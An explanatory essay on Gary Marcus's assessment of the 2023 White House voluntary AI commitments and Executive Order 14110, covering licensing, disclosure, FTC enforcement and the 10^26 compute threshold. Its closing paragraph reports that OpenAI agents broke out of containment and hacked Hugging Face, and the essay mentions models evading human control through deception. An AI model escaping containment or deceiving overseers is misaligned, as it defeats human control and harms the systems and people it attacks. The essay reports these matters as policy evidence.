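# Gary Marcus on the White House voluntary AI commitments and Biden's executive order

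## What Marcus wanted from government before the White House acted

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust by seven AI companies. In October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed federal agencies to work on AI and imposed reporting requirements on some developers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, judged both actions against what he had already told the US Senate the government should do.

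Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He wrote his dissertation with the psychologist Steven Pinker on why children say "goed" instead of "went". That question led him to study how neural networks, the forerunners of today's chatbots, learn differently from people. He later co-founded two AI companies, Geometric Intelligence and Robust.AI. His complaint about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has hardly changed in years. He told Hendrix (2024), in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, that they approximate the statistics of what people have written and cannot reliably check a sentence against the facts. He wants researchers to combine them with the older tradition of AI that works with explicit rules and symbols, and he doubts that making the models larger will achieve the same thing. He said of deep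 learning in 2012 that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon, and he repeated the line in a 2023 talk at the International Monetary Fund.

Marcus worries about the technology because he thinks it is oversold. He reasons that a system that makes things up does damage in proportion to the number of people who rely on it, and companies had put such systems in front of millions. His argument requires the systems to be unreliable and widely used, but not anywhere near human intelligence. He has never relied much on the more dramatic fears. As late as September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that he does not worry too much about extinction.

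Microsoft's release of a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023 moved Marcus from science to policy. The chatbot, known inside the company as Sydney, advised the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose to get a divorce. In 2016 Microsoft had pulled an earlier chatbot, Tay, within hours when it began to produce Nazi slogans, but this time it patched the product and kept it running. *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, which Marcus wrote that month with the Canadian member of parliament Michelle Rempel Garner, discussed the episode. Marcus later told senators that he would have withdrawn Sydney for a while, and that Microsoft's decision not to was his wake-up call.

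### What he asked of the Senate

On 16 May 2023, Marcus testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the exchange. Marcus described a chatbot that had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Another chatbot, which its makers had offered to millions of children, advised a user posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man.

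Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. Marcus first named a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines: if a company means to introduce something to a hundred million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." His second was a nimble agency that keeps watching products after release and can call them back. The third was public money for research into AI that can reason about its own conduct, since he thought the current kind poor at behaving ethically or honestly. (Kennedy said of the first that he wasn't sure he agreed with it.)

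Marcus also told the hearing that independent scientists should get access to the systems before release, in something like a clinical trial. He wanted an enforcement arm that could inspect models and their training data and run its own tests. He said the agency should probably be at cabinet level, because the risks are many and the expertise is scattered. Arguing for an agency in 2024, he told Hendrix that nobody wants senators studying the charts to decide whether a new weight-loss drug is safe, and that they are no better placed to judge each new language model.

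Altman also asked for a licensing agency, along with safety tests and independent audits, but he and Marcus disagreed about which systems needed review. Altman said that licensing was meant for far more powerful future systems and that existing models did not need it. Marcus wanted the review to cover products already on sale. He had signed the open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but he told Senator Josh Hawley that the moratorium he really cared about was on deployment, until companies had good safety cases.

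Marcus was more specific four weeks later, when he answered the senators' follow-up questions. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, dated 13 June, Marcus (2023) asked for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that weighs the risks and benefits of large-scale deployments, and for audits after release, with the government compelling companies to comply. Companies would have to submit a safety case for outside experts to evaluate, and the experts could demand more data or further safeguards. He also wanted licensing and watermarking of generative systems, so that investigators could trace a harm to its source. He said he was no expert on designing an agency, and offered the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point for discussion.

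### Approval and disclosure

Montgomery gave the senators the clearest alternative. IBM wanted what it called precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI that would be strictest where the risk is highest. Companies would disclose their training data and their models' performance, carry out impact assessments, and attest to having done the assessments. She did not think a new agency was needed. Marcus did not object to disclosure, and warmly supported Senator Richard Blumenthal's idea of "nutrition labels" for AI, but he thought disclosure was not enough.

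Suppose a company wants to offer a new chatbot to a hundred million people. If the law requires only disclosure, the company tests the model, reports the results and releases the chatbot. If the report reveals a weakness, customers may stay away and an agency may open a case under any law that applies. But by then the chatbot is already in use, and the people who object to it have to show that it does harm.

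Under an approval system, a company must argue to a regulator, with evidence, that the benefits of its product outweigh the risks. Independent reviewers examine the argument, and the company cannot get a licence or release the product until they accept it. Missing evidence therefore prevents a release, just as a drug maker cannot sell a drug without doing the trial. Under disclosure, a company can go ahead even if nobody has looked into a possible danger.

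Marcus gave the example of AutoGPT, open-source software that let a language model write code and act on the internet with little supervision. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that an external agency should be able to say it needs reassurance about cybersecurity before such software is released.

AutoGPT is an awkward example for Marcus's own scheme, which would trigger review by scale. He told the hearing that a company might deploy to a million or ten million people without outside scrutiny, but not to a hundred million. AutoGPT was free code that some programmers posted online a few weeks after OpenAI released the plug-ins that inspired it, so there was no hundred-million-user launch for a regulator to delay. Altman proposed setting the threshold by computing power or, preferably, by what a model can do, and a capability threshold seems better suited to dangers like this one.

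The drug analogy is also weak because a drug company tests one compound against one disease, whereas a chatbot has no fixed list of uses, so it is not obvious what the trial should measure. Marcus partly conceded this when he said that the biggest scientific challenge is to learn how models generalise beyond what they have memorised, and that a test means little if the answers were in the training data. He keeps pressing for access to that data because reviewers could not do their job without it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval regulation for the most advanced AI, argues for taking the idea seriously but lists several steps that governments should pursue before they apply it to such models.

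Hawley suggested simply letting people sue. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. He wanted lawsuits as well as a regulator, and he has kept that position. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) returned to the exchange and pointed out that aviation has both.

### Who writes the rules

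The hearing delighted Marcus, but within weeks he was worrying about what would come of it. In his June 2023 essay *Two models of AI oversight*, he welcomed the speed at which governments were moving. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just called for an international AI research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, an idea Marcus had suggested in 2017 to little response. The essay's two models are a good future and a bad one, and he thought the outcome depended on how far governments would stand up to the big technology companies.

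Marcus feared regulatory capture, in which governments make rules that entrench the leading companies and do too little for everyone else. He took it as a bad sign that the announcements of Vice President Kamala Harris's May meeting with technology executives scarcely mentioned scientists. Microsoft was declaring that transparency and safety were key while running Bing on GPT-4, whose workings and training data outside scientists could not examine. "We don't need more photo opportunities, we need regulation – with teeth," he wrote. At an absolute minimum, he wanted an approval process for any AI deployed at large scale and audits by independent outsiders after release. He also wanted labels on machine-generated content, consent from copyright holders and strong liability laws. He argued that nobody would leave the pharmaceutical industry to regulate itself and that AI should be treated the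 same way.

This is thin evidence of capture, because the essay points to a meeting with executives but doesn't name any rule they wrote. It reads better as a prediction, and the voluntary commitments in July provided an early test.

### Does licensing protect the big companies?

Critics raise the same fear about Marcus's own proposals. Large companies can easily afford the fees and lawyers a licence requires, so a licensing regime may shut out the small competitors who would otherwise keep them in check. Michael Rosen, an attorney, argues in *AI in the Crosshairs*, his Washington Free Beacon review of Marcus's 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, that the AI giants largely want regulation because it would lock in their lead. He would rather have industry associations set enforceable standards. Jewell's *Book Commentary*, a review for the Arts Fuse, also concludes that Marcus's rules would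 serve those already in power, but its argument is about intellectual property. Jewell argues that the wealthy have spent decades shaping copyright law to their own benefit, while ordinary people have got used to piracy and free software and have little reason to support new rules and little interest in them.

Marcus had raised the licensing problem himself. Asked at the hearing about the risks of an agency, he described rules that would do little for the public but be so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". His best answer is in the written replies, where small research deployments would need little more than simple registration and heavy scrutiny would begin only at large scale. That would protect a university group or a new company with a few thousand users, but it would do less for a start-up whose product suddenly becomes popular, because the full review would arrive just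 as the company began to threaten the incumbents.

Marcus also disputes Rosen's account of what the big companies want. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, written in 2024, he recalled that Altman had praised regulation in the Senate while his team worked behind the scenes to water down the European Union's AI Act. He added that most of the big companies had joined a lobby that fought SB-1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. This is fair evidence against Rosen, but it isn't decisive. By the time Marcus wrote, SB-1047 was mainly about liability, and a company could oppose it and still welcome a licence that its smaller rivals could not afford. Marcus also mentions that many start-ups fought the bill, which is what Rosen would expect.

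Marcus has less to say to Jewell. In his written replies, he would let companies train on copyrighted work only if its owner opts in and they pay for a licence. That would pay artists, but it would also add another cost that rich companies can afford more easily than poor ones, which the replies do not address. Marcus more or less concedes that the public is indifferent. He told Hendrix that he was not very optimistic, and that he wrote the book hoping to get voters to care about technology policy as much as they do about immigration or the economy.

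### Three questions

Most of what Marcus asked for needs Congress. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies on how to use the powers and money that existing laws give them. It cannot set up a licensing system for AI or impose new fines on companies unless a statute already allows it, and a later president can revoke it. In 2024, Marcus did not expect Congress to create the agency he wanted any time soon. Two years later, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) repeated that the country certainly needs one.

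In the meantime, he judged measures that fell well short of what he wanted. Three questions recur in his assessments, though they come from separate texts and he does not present them as a list.

- Is the measure binding? At the hearing he said that there was already wide agreement on principles such as transparency, and that the real question was how to "put some teeth in it".
- Is the testing independent? A company's report on its own product does not count for him, whether it comes before release or after.
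- Does it cover the full range of harms? He speaks of many risks, among them bias, disinformation, defamation and invasion of privacy, besides the threats to jobs, intellectual property and the environment.

Marcus was willing to support a bill that fell short of what he wanted. He said SB-1047 was too narrow and that last-minute amendments had removed both the new state agency and the duty to certify safety tests under penalty of perjury. He still urged California to pass it because he thought it might make even one company think harder about what it was doing.

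## The July 2023 voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, two months after the Senate hearing, seven companies announced eight voluntary commitments on AI at the White House. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the commitments and calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. So the White House agreed with Marcus that AI needed new laws and enforcement. The remaining dispute was over whether promises would do any good in the meantime and whether they would bring a law closer.

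### What the companies promised

An outsider could check some of the commitments much more easily than others.

1. Companies will run red-team tests, in which people try to make a system fail or do harm, using both their own staff and independent experts. The tests cover weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. Companies also publish their procedures, so an outsider can see that they described some testing but not how hard the testers tried.
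2. Companies will share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Anyone can see which companies have joined a forum for this. What they tell each other there is mostly private.
3. Companies will protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, against hackers and disloyal employees. Outsiders can hardly check this, and companies have good reason to keep the details secret.
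4. Companies will reward outsiders who report faults, for instance through bounties. This is easy to check, because a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts no reports.
5. Companies will mark AI-generated audio and images, and provide tools for telling whether their system made a particular item. Outsiders can test both.
6. Companies will publish reports on significant new models, covering their abilities, limitations, safety tests and social risks. Anyone can check that a report exists, but only the company knows what it left out.
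7. Companies will prioritise research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They also "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams and protecting children, and no outsider could say when a company has done enough of that.
8. Companies will support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help workers and citizens understand the technology. Almost any AI company could point to something it has done under this heading.

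The companies said they would start immediately, but the text sets no completion deadlines, names nobody to enforce the promises, and contains no penalties. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that there seemed to be no benchmarks for judging whether a company had kept its word. The White House could not say when companies would report on their progress or when outsiders would check it.

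In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien point out a more basic gap in the commitments, which do not explain how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find a serious danger, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight promises, although the preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before the public gets them. Marcus had told the Senate that this kind of disclosure system was not enough.

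The commitments were also narrow in scope. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. This was much closer to Altman's position at the Senate hearing than to Marcus's. Under the July wording, these commitments would not cover a new model from a company behind the leaders if it only matched GPT-4. The September version fixed this by comparing each new model with the same company's best existing one.

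Axios also listed subjects that the pledges left out, including the data companies train on, payment for copyrighted work and the effect on jobs. Marcus had raised all of them in the spring. Ee and O'Brien added that the promise to mark AI-generated content covers sound and images but apparently not text, so it would not apply to written disinformation. They said that text is hard to watermark and that the reason for the omission was unclear.

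### Marcus's case against pledges

Searches found no comment by Marcus from July to September 2023 on the commitments themselves. His objection to them has to be inferred from what he wrote shortly before they were announced and in the following year.

Marcus's best argument dates from June 2023, when people kept asking whether Altman was sincere in calling for regulation. He replied in *Two models of AI oversight* that he thought so, at least in part, but that it didn't matter. Microsoft was rumoured to have access to all of OpenAI's models, so its chief executive, Satya Nadella, could race ahead even if Altman was worried. The same reasoning applies to pledges, since a company can make one honestly and still abandon it when a competitor or partner decides to move faster.

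Marcus was open to some voluntary arrangements. In his slides for the International Monetary Fund that month, *A very very brief history of AI so far*, he proposed an international agency for AI and commented, "voluntary is a good start; maybe not enough in long run". He was referring to the agency, so the remark is weak evidence of his view of company promises.

By 2024 Marcus was harsher. In *We can't trust the fox to guard the henhouse*, written the day after he finished *Taming Silicon Valley*, he said the industry wanted "self-regulation", which in his view meant freedom to do more or less as it liked. He argued that governments had allowed this with social media and that the result was a disaster. He traced his disillusionment with Washington to the White House meeting of May 2023 and a closed Senate meeting with technology executives that September. He doesn't mention the July pledges,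 which came between the two meetings.

The book came out in September 2024. In an extract, *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, Marcus complains that big technology companies say they are working on the safety of future AI "without any real accountability" while doing far too little about present harms. The extract does not discuss the 2023 pledges either. Rosen's review in the Washington Free Beacon quotes the book as criticising Silicon Valley for seeking "voluntary rather than mandatory commitments", the closest of these statements to the White House's own terms.

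Marcus gave Hendrix some examples that month. He said a company worth a trillion dollars or more might donate a million to fight disinformation, which he called a fig leaf. He also cited Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had written a book about responsible AI before the Sydney episode. Smith was among the executives expected at the White House on 21 July. Marcus said that Silicon Valley companies had come to make promises freely because nobody holds them to their word. He was talking about driverless cars and human-level AI, but a safety promise with no penalty attached has the same weakness.

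Marcus's arguments here are against self-regulation in general. He does not go through the eight commitments in any of these texts or show that a company broke one.

### A promise now or a law later

One defence of the commitments is that Congress wasn't about to pass anything. Brandie Nonnecke, then director of a technology policy lab at Berkeley, was sceptical at first, telling Tech Brew (2023) that the companies wanted to help write the test they would be graded on. Six days later, she argued in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Nonnecke, 2023) that the pledges might be the strongest step available in the US, where party politics so often blocks legislation.

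Nonnecke also thought that voluntary commitments could avoid a legal problem. Maryland had passed a law requiring online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, and in *Washington Post v. McManus* a court struck it down because compelling the platforms to speak violated the First Amendment. A law forcing AI companies to publish their data and models might also be struck down, or spend years in court. This is a fair warning about compulsory publication, but it applies less to Marcus's main proposal, since a safety case goes to a regulator, not the public.

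However, she overstates what the companies offered in exchange, writing that they agreed to invest in tools that would give auditors and researchers access to data and models. In the White House text, the companies promise tools for recognising content that their systems made, and bounties for people who find faults. They don't promise researchers the access to training data that Marcus had asked for.

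In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that pledges can turn into law. He compares AI with early aviation. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily, the practices that worked became standard, and regulators later based formal rules on them. On this view, a voluntary period lets lawmakers see which rules are workable before they impose them on everyone.

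Pledges might also matter in court before any new law exists. Wildeford explains that knowing what similar companies normally do helps a judge decide whether a company was negligent. If most AI developers test for a certain danger, a developer that skips the test and causes harm will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. Marcus wants lawsuits alongside regulation, so he might welcome this, but it only helps after somebody has been hurt.

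Wildeford acknowledges that companies can withdraw from a pledge whenever they like, and he cites Google's decision to drop its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. If one company cuts corners, its more careful rivals lose ground and feel pressure to follow, which is a more general version of Marcus's point about Nadella. Aviation also had decades to turn custom into law, and Wildeford doubts there will be as much time with AI. He concludes that the pledges probably need to become binding.

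Pledges may even delay a law. Axios warned on the first day that they could be an excuse to go slow on tougher bills, and Ee and O'Brien left open whether they would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". In 2024 Marcus complained that Congress had still not passed a single AI law. The 2023 pledges did lead quickly to an executive order, which the White House was already drafting when it announced them. They look much less successful as a route to federal legislation. In September 2026 the leaders of several of the same companies returned to the White House to sign another voluntary accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of this proves that the pledges blocked a law, since Congress may simply have been unable to agree on one.

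### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce them?

Four days after the announcement, the law firm Kelley Drye published *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023). It argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can enforce the pledges under existing law. The FTC Act lets the agency act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving them, even if it made the promise voluntarily. State authorities have almost identical powers.

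The FTC has brought this sort of case before, against numerous companies that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes, two voluntary schemes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. It has also challenged companies that said they followed the advertising industry's own code. It does not appear to have brought a case over the White House AI pledges.

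To win a deception case, the FTC would first have to identify a claim the company made to consumers. The White House ceremony helps, as do the posts in which Microsoft, Google and OpenAI repeated or explained the commitments on their websites. The agency would then have to show that the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable person. It looks at the overall impression, so careful wording wouldn't necessarily protect the company. Finally, the claim must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do, such as which chatbot they choose.

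Kelley Drye identifies two promises as already specific enough to act on: internal and external testing for the listed risks, and public reporting of what a system can and can't do. The bounty promise also looks specific enough. If a company falsely said it had hired outside testers for a new model, the FTC would have a good case. Its case would be much weaker against a company that hired two testers for a week, because the commitments don't specify how much testing is enough. The promise to "prioritize" research on social risks would be nearly impossible to enforce. Kelley Drye concedes that words like this leave wiggle room.

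Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the FTC can demand documents. In July 2023, the press reported that the agency was already investigating OpenAI. But a deception case depends on a company pretending to keep a promise, so the FTC would find it hard to make a company continue testing after it had openly dropped its pledge.

Marcus came closest to answering this in September 2024, when he told Hendrix that the FTC under its chair, Lina Khan, was doing an amazing job with the powers it had. He still wanted a new agency, and he gave defamation as an example of a gap in existing law, because it usually depends on intent and a chatbot has none. Kelley Drye's lawyers don't really disagree with him, since they say the pledges are no substitute for legislation. But their argument does show that a voluntary pledge may still be enforceable, at least for the more precise promises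 and for companies that still claim to keep them.

### What the companies disclosed

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether the companies kept their word. It scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. The questions were based on the White House's own wording of the eight commitments. A company got a point for each action if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had taken that action. Leaks and press reports did not count.

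Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 52%, 53% or 54%, depending on the version of the paper, and the listed company scores average 52.5%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each got 67%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, although Inflection scored 37%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged less than 45%.

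The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored above two-thirds. (The body of the paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is too high to be consistent with these scores.) The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who find faults, and eight companies scored zero. This result is more damning because a company that offers a bounty has good reason to advertise it.

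Companies scored even lower on some individual questions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only they showed red-team tests covering all the listed risks. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Every company did report what its models could do, which also helps market them.

These scores measure disclosure, and a company may do things it doesn't disclose. Only the sixth of the eight commitments is mainly a promise to publish. A company that scores zero for weight security may guard its weights badly, or it may guard them well without disclosing how. The commitment may also hardly apply to it, since some signatories don't mainly develop models.

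The scoring is generous in other places. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps that a company's other actions undercut. Meta got the child protection point for working with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

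The study also cannot show that the pledges changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models and published reports without them. The six highest-scoring companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, so they may have scored well because they were already the most interested in safety.

The study gives Marcus some support, though less than the low average suggests. It doesn't show that companies broke half their promises, and the large companies he distrusts most did better than the smaller ones. But OpenAI's 83% is based on its own account of itself, and Marcus wants independent checks of such accounts. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern. They found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the pledges, and that more than two years later the public still couldn't tell what many of the companies had done. One modest remedy they suggest, which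 the 2023 commitments didn't require, is for each company to publish a report six months after signing that lists what it has done about each promise.

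## Executive Order 14110: a high bar without enough teeth

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The White House released a fact sheet first, and Marcus wrote about it in *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI* before he could read the order. In the essay's subtitle, he calls the order a great start that perhaps doesn't go far enough.

Marcus liked much of the order. Its fact sheet covered bioweapons, cybersecurity, privacy, bias, criminal justice, education, workers' rights and more, and he thought it was a good sign that he couldn't summarise it quickly. He also liked that the order addressed both current and long-term risks.

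A British journalist asked Marcus whether the order undercut Rishi Sunak's AI summit later that week. Marcus replied that the order "sets a high initial bar". He thought the summit seemed to have narrowed its focus mainly to long-term risk, and he wasn't sure what authority it had or whether it would produce anything enforceable. In June he had been much more enthusiastic about Sunak's plans. The comparison is a little unfair to the summit, since a meeting of governments can't impose duties on companies by itself, whereas a president can at least give orders to his own agencies.

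Marcus's doubts centred on one passage of the fact sheet. Companies developing a foundation model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health would have to notify the government when training it and share the results of all their red-team tests. Marcus wanted to know which products this covered, who would decide that a risk was serious, and who would see the results. He also suspected that a company could report a dangerous product and then release it anyway. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the full text published in the Federal Register, answers most of these questions.

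### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to impose the reporting duty within 90 days. Companies had to tell the federal government about any powerful models they were training or planning to train, and how they protected the training from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model weights, how the weights were protected from theft, the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the models safer. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power, regardless of its use.

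The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require things of private companies for national defense. Anyone who wilfully withholds information the government has properly demanded under the act risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model, but few executives would want to risk prison. This part of the order was therefore binding, unlike the July commitments. Officials could, for example, demand an account of how a company guarded its model's weights.

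Section 4.2 required the Secretary to propose a second set of rules, under a separate law on economic emergencies. These rules would require American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

Much of the breadth that Marcus admired came through guidelines rather than binding rules. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI, to promote "consensus industry standards". It also told agencies to take steps towards making some safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, but that would have required further action by regulators.

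### Marcus's questions and the final text

Marcus asked whether the reporting duty covered only military purchases or also consumer products such as a chatbot psychiatrist. It applied to developers of what the order calls dual-use foundation models, whoever their customers were. Section 3 defines these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in a wide range of contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

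The reporting requirements in section 4.2 would not have done much about a bad chatbot psychiatrist. If the chatbot ran on a large enough model, the model's developer would have had to report tests for bioweapons and hacking risks, but not specifically whether the chatbot gave dangerous advice to a suicidal patient. If it ran on a smaller model, the developer would have had nothing to report. The order's statement of principles promised that the government would enforce existing consumer protection laws against AI products, but that was already the government's job.

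The final text was better than Marcus feared on who decides what counts as a serious risk. He expected companies to argue that their products didn't reach the risk threshold. The order left the technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and update the conditions regularly. Until the Secretary set them, the threshold was the amount of computation used in training, which a company can measure and which is much harder to dispute than whether a model is dangerous.

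The test results went to the government, but Section 4.2 did not require anyone to publish them or show them to independent scientists, so Marcus was right to worry about that. He had also asked whether the reports would come before or after release. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" and include their plans, so officials should have heard about a model long before its release. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. According to *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Akin Gump, companies would report every quarter on their plans for the following six months, and the bureau would then send them further questions.

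Those further questions also bear on Marcus's worry about what happens if scientists foresee a risk that the company hasn't properly tested for. The order required NIST to write guidance on red-team testing, and companies would report their results on tests that followed it. That would have given the government a say in what counts as a good test, even if the company's own staff ran it. But NIST had until late July 2024 to finish the guidance, while the reporting requirement was due at the end of January. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. Read literally, this means a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

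Marcus was also right about release, because nothing in section 4.2 let the government stop or delay a product. If a company found that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, it could report the finding and release the model the next day, much as it could have under the July commitments. The order did ensure that the government knew, but this fell far short of the FDA-style approval Marcus wanted.

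### The foundation-model loophole

A few minutes after publishing the essay, Marcus added an update. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies autonomous vehicle safety, had pointed out what he called a loophole "big enough to sail an aircraft carrier through". The reporting duty covered only foundation models, and a lot of AI doesn't use them. Marcus wrote that few driverless cars had probably relied on them much until recently. He added that a company could attach other gadgets to a foundation model and claim the result was something else.

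Cummings's point still applies to the final text. A driving system trained on road data isn't applicable across a wide range of contexts, so it falls outside the definition however many people it might injure. Biology is a partial exception, because the order set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and many of those are specialised too. The duty to report large computing clusters also applied regardless of the kind of AI.

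Marcus's further point about gadgets is weaker. Section 3 defines an AI model as a component of a larger system, so a foundation model would still count as a foundation model after a company added other software to it. The order's definition of a foundation model also covers models with safeguards meant to stop users from reaching their dangerous abilities. A lawyer might still dispute phrases in it like "a wide range of contexts".

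The loophole for driverless cars is reasonable if the duty was meant to warn the government about models that could help people make weapons, and cars already have a safety regulator that can order recalls. But the duty left out a great deal if it was meant to protect the public from dangerous AI in general, which is closer to what Marcus wants.

### The 10^26 threshold

The interim trigger for most models was 10^26 operations, the calculations a computer performs during training. (For models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10^23, a thousand times lower.) The smallest computing cluster that the order required owners to report could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, it would reach 10^26 in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A real training run would take longer, because chips never sustain their theoretical maximum.

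Marcus had asked whether GPT-4 would count and, if not, what it would take for a successor such as Gemini to count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used for AI models, has published estimates that allow a rough answer.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Share of the trigger | Days on the 10^20 cluster at full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | 2.4 |
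| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | 7.4 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% | 53 |

GPT-4 would not have reached the order's reporting threshold. Epoch AI estimated its training compute from the hardware and the length of training, and rates the estimate as low-precision, but the true figure would have to be nearly five times higher for GPT-4 to qualify. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is less certain, because its true figure would only have to be twice Epoch AI's estimate. That estimate relies partly on test scores, and estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

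Epoch AI estimates that the first model to exceed the order's main trigger was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. President Trump had rescinded the order on 20 January, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. So if these estimates are right, no company released a model above the main trigger while the order was in force. Companies may still have had something to report, because the duty covered planned and ongoing training, and xAI must have planned Grok-3 before January. But ChatGPT, which about a hundred million people were using every week in late 2023, ran on models below the trigger, whereas Marcus's own test would have covered it because that test depends on the number of users.

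The White House probably never meant the trigger to cover GPT-4. It was set at a few times the computation used to train the largest models of 2023 and would cover the next generation, on the assumption that more capable models would need more computation. That assumption has not held up well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suspects that the largest Claude models used more. Even so, a rule with the order's interim trigger would have missed most of the models a leading company released in 2026.

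Better training methods are a large part of the reason. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that would have taken 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take an eighth of that, or 1.25 × 10^25, by late 2026. To keep covering models of the same ability, a regulator would have to halve its threshold every year too. If it left the threshold alone, the rule would gradually stop covering those models without anyone voting to weaken it.

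Anthropic has drawn a similar lesson. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company had recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's own models, and wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as computation. OpenAI's agents had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 figure alone had left this incident outside regulation. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in its safety law, SB 53.

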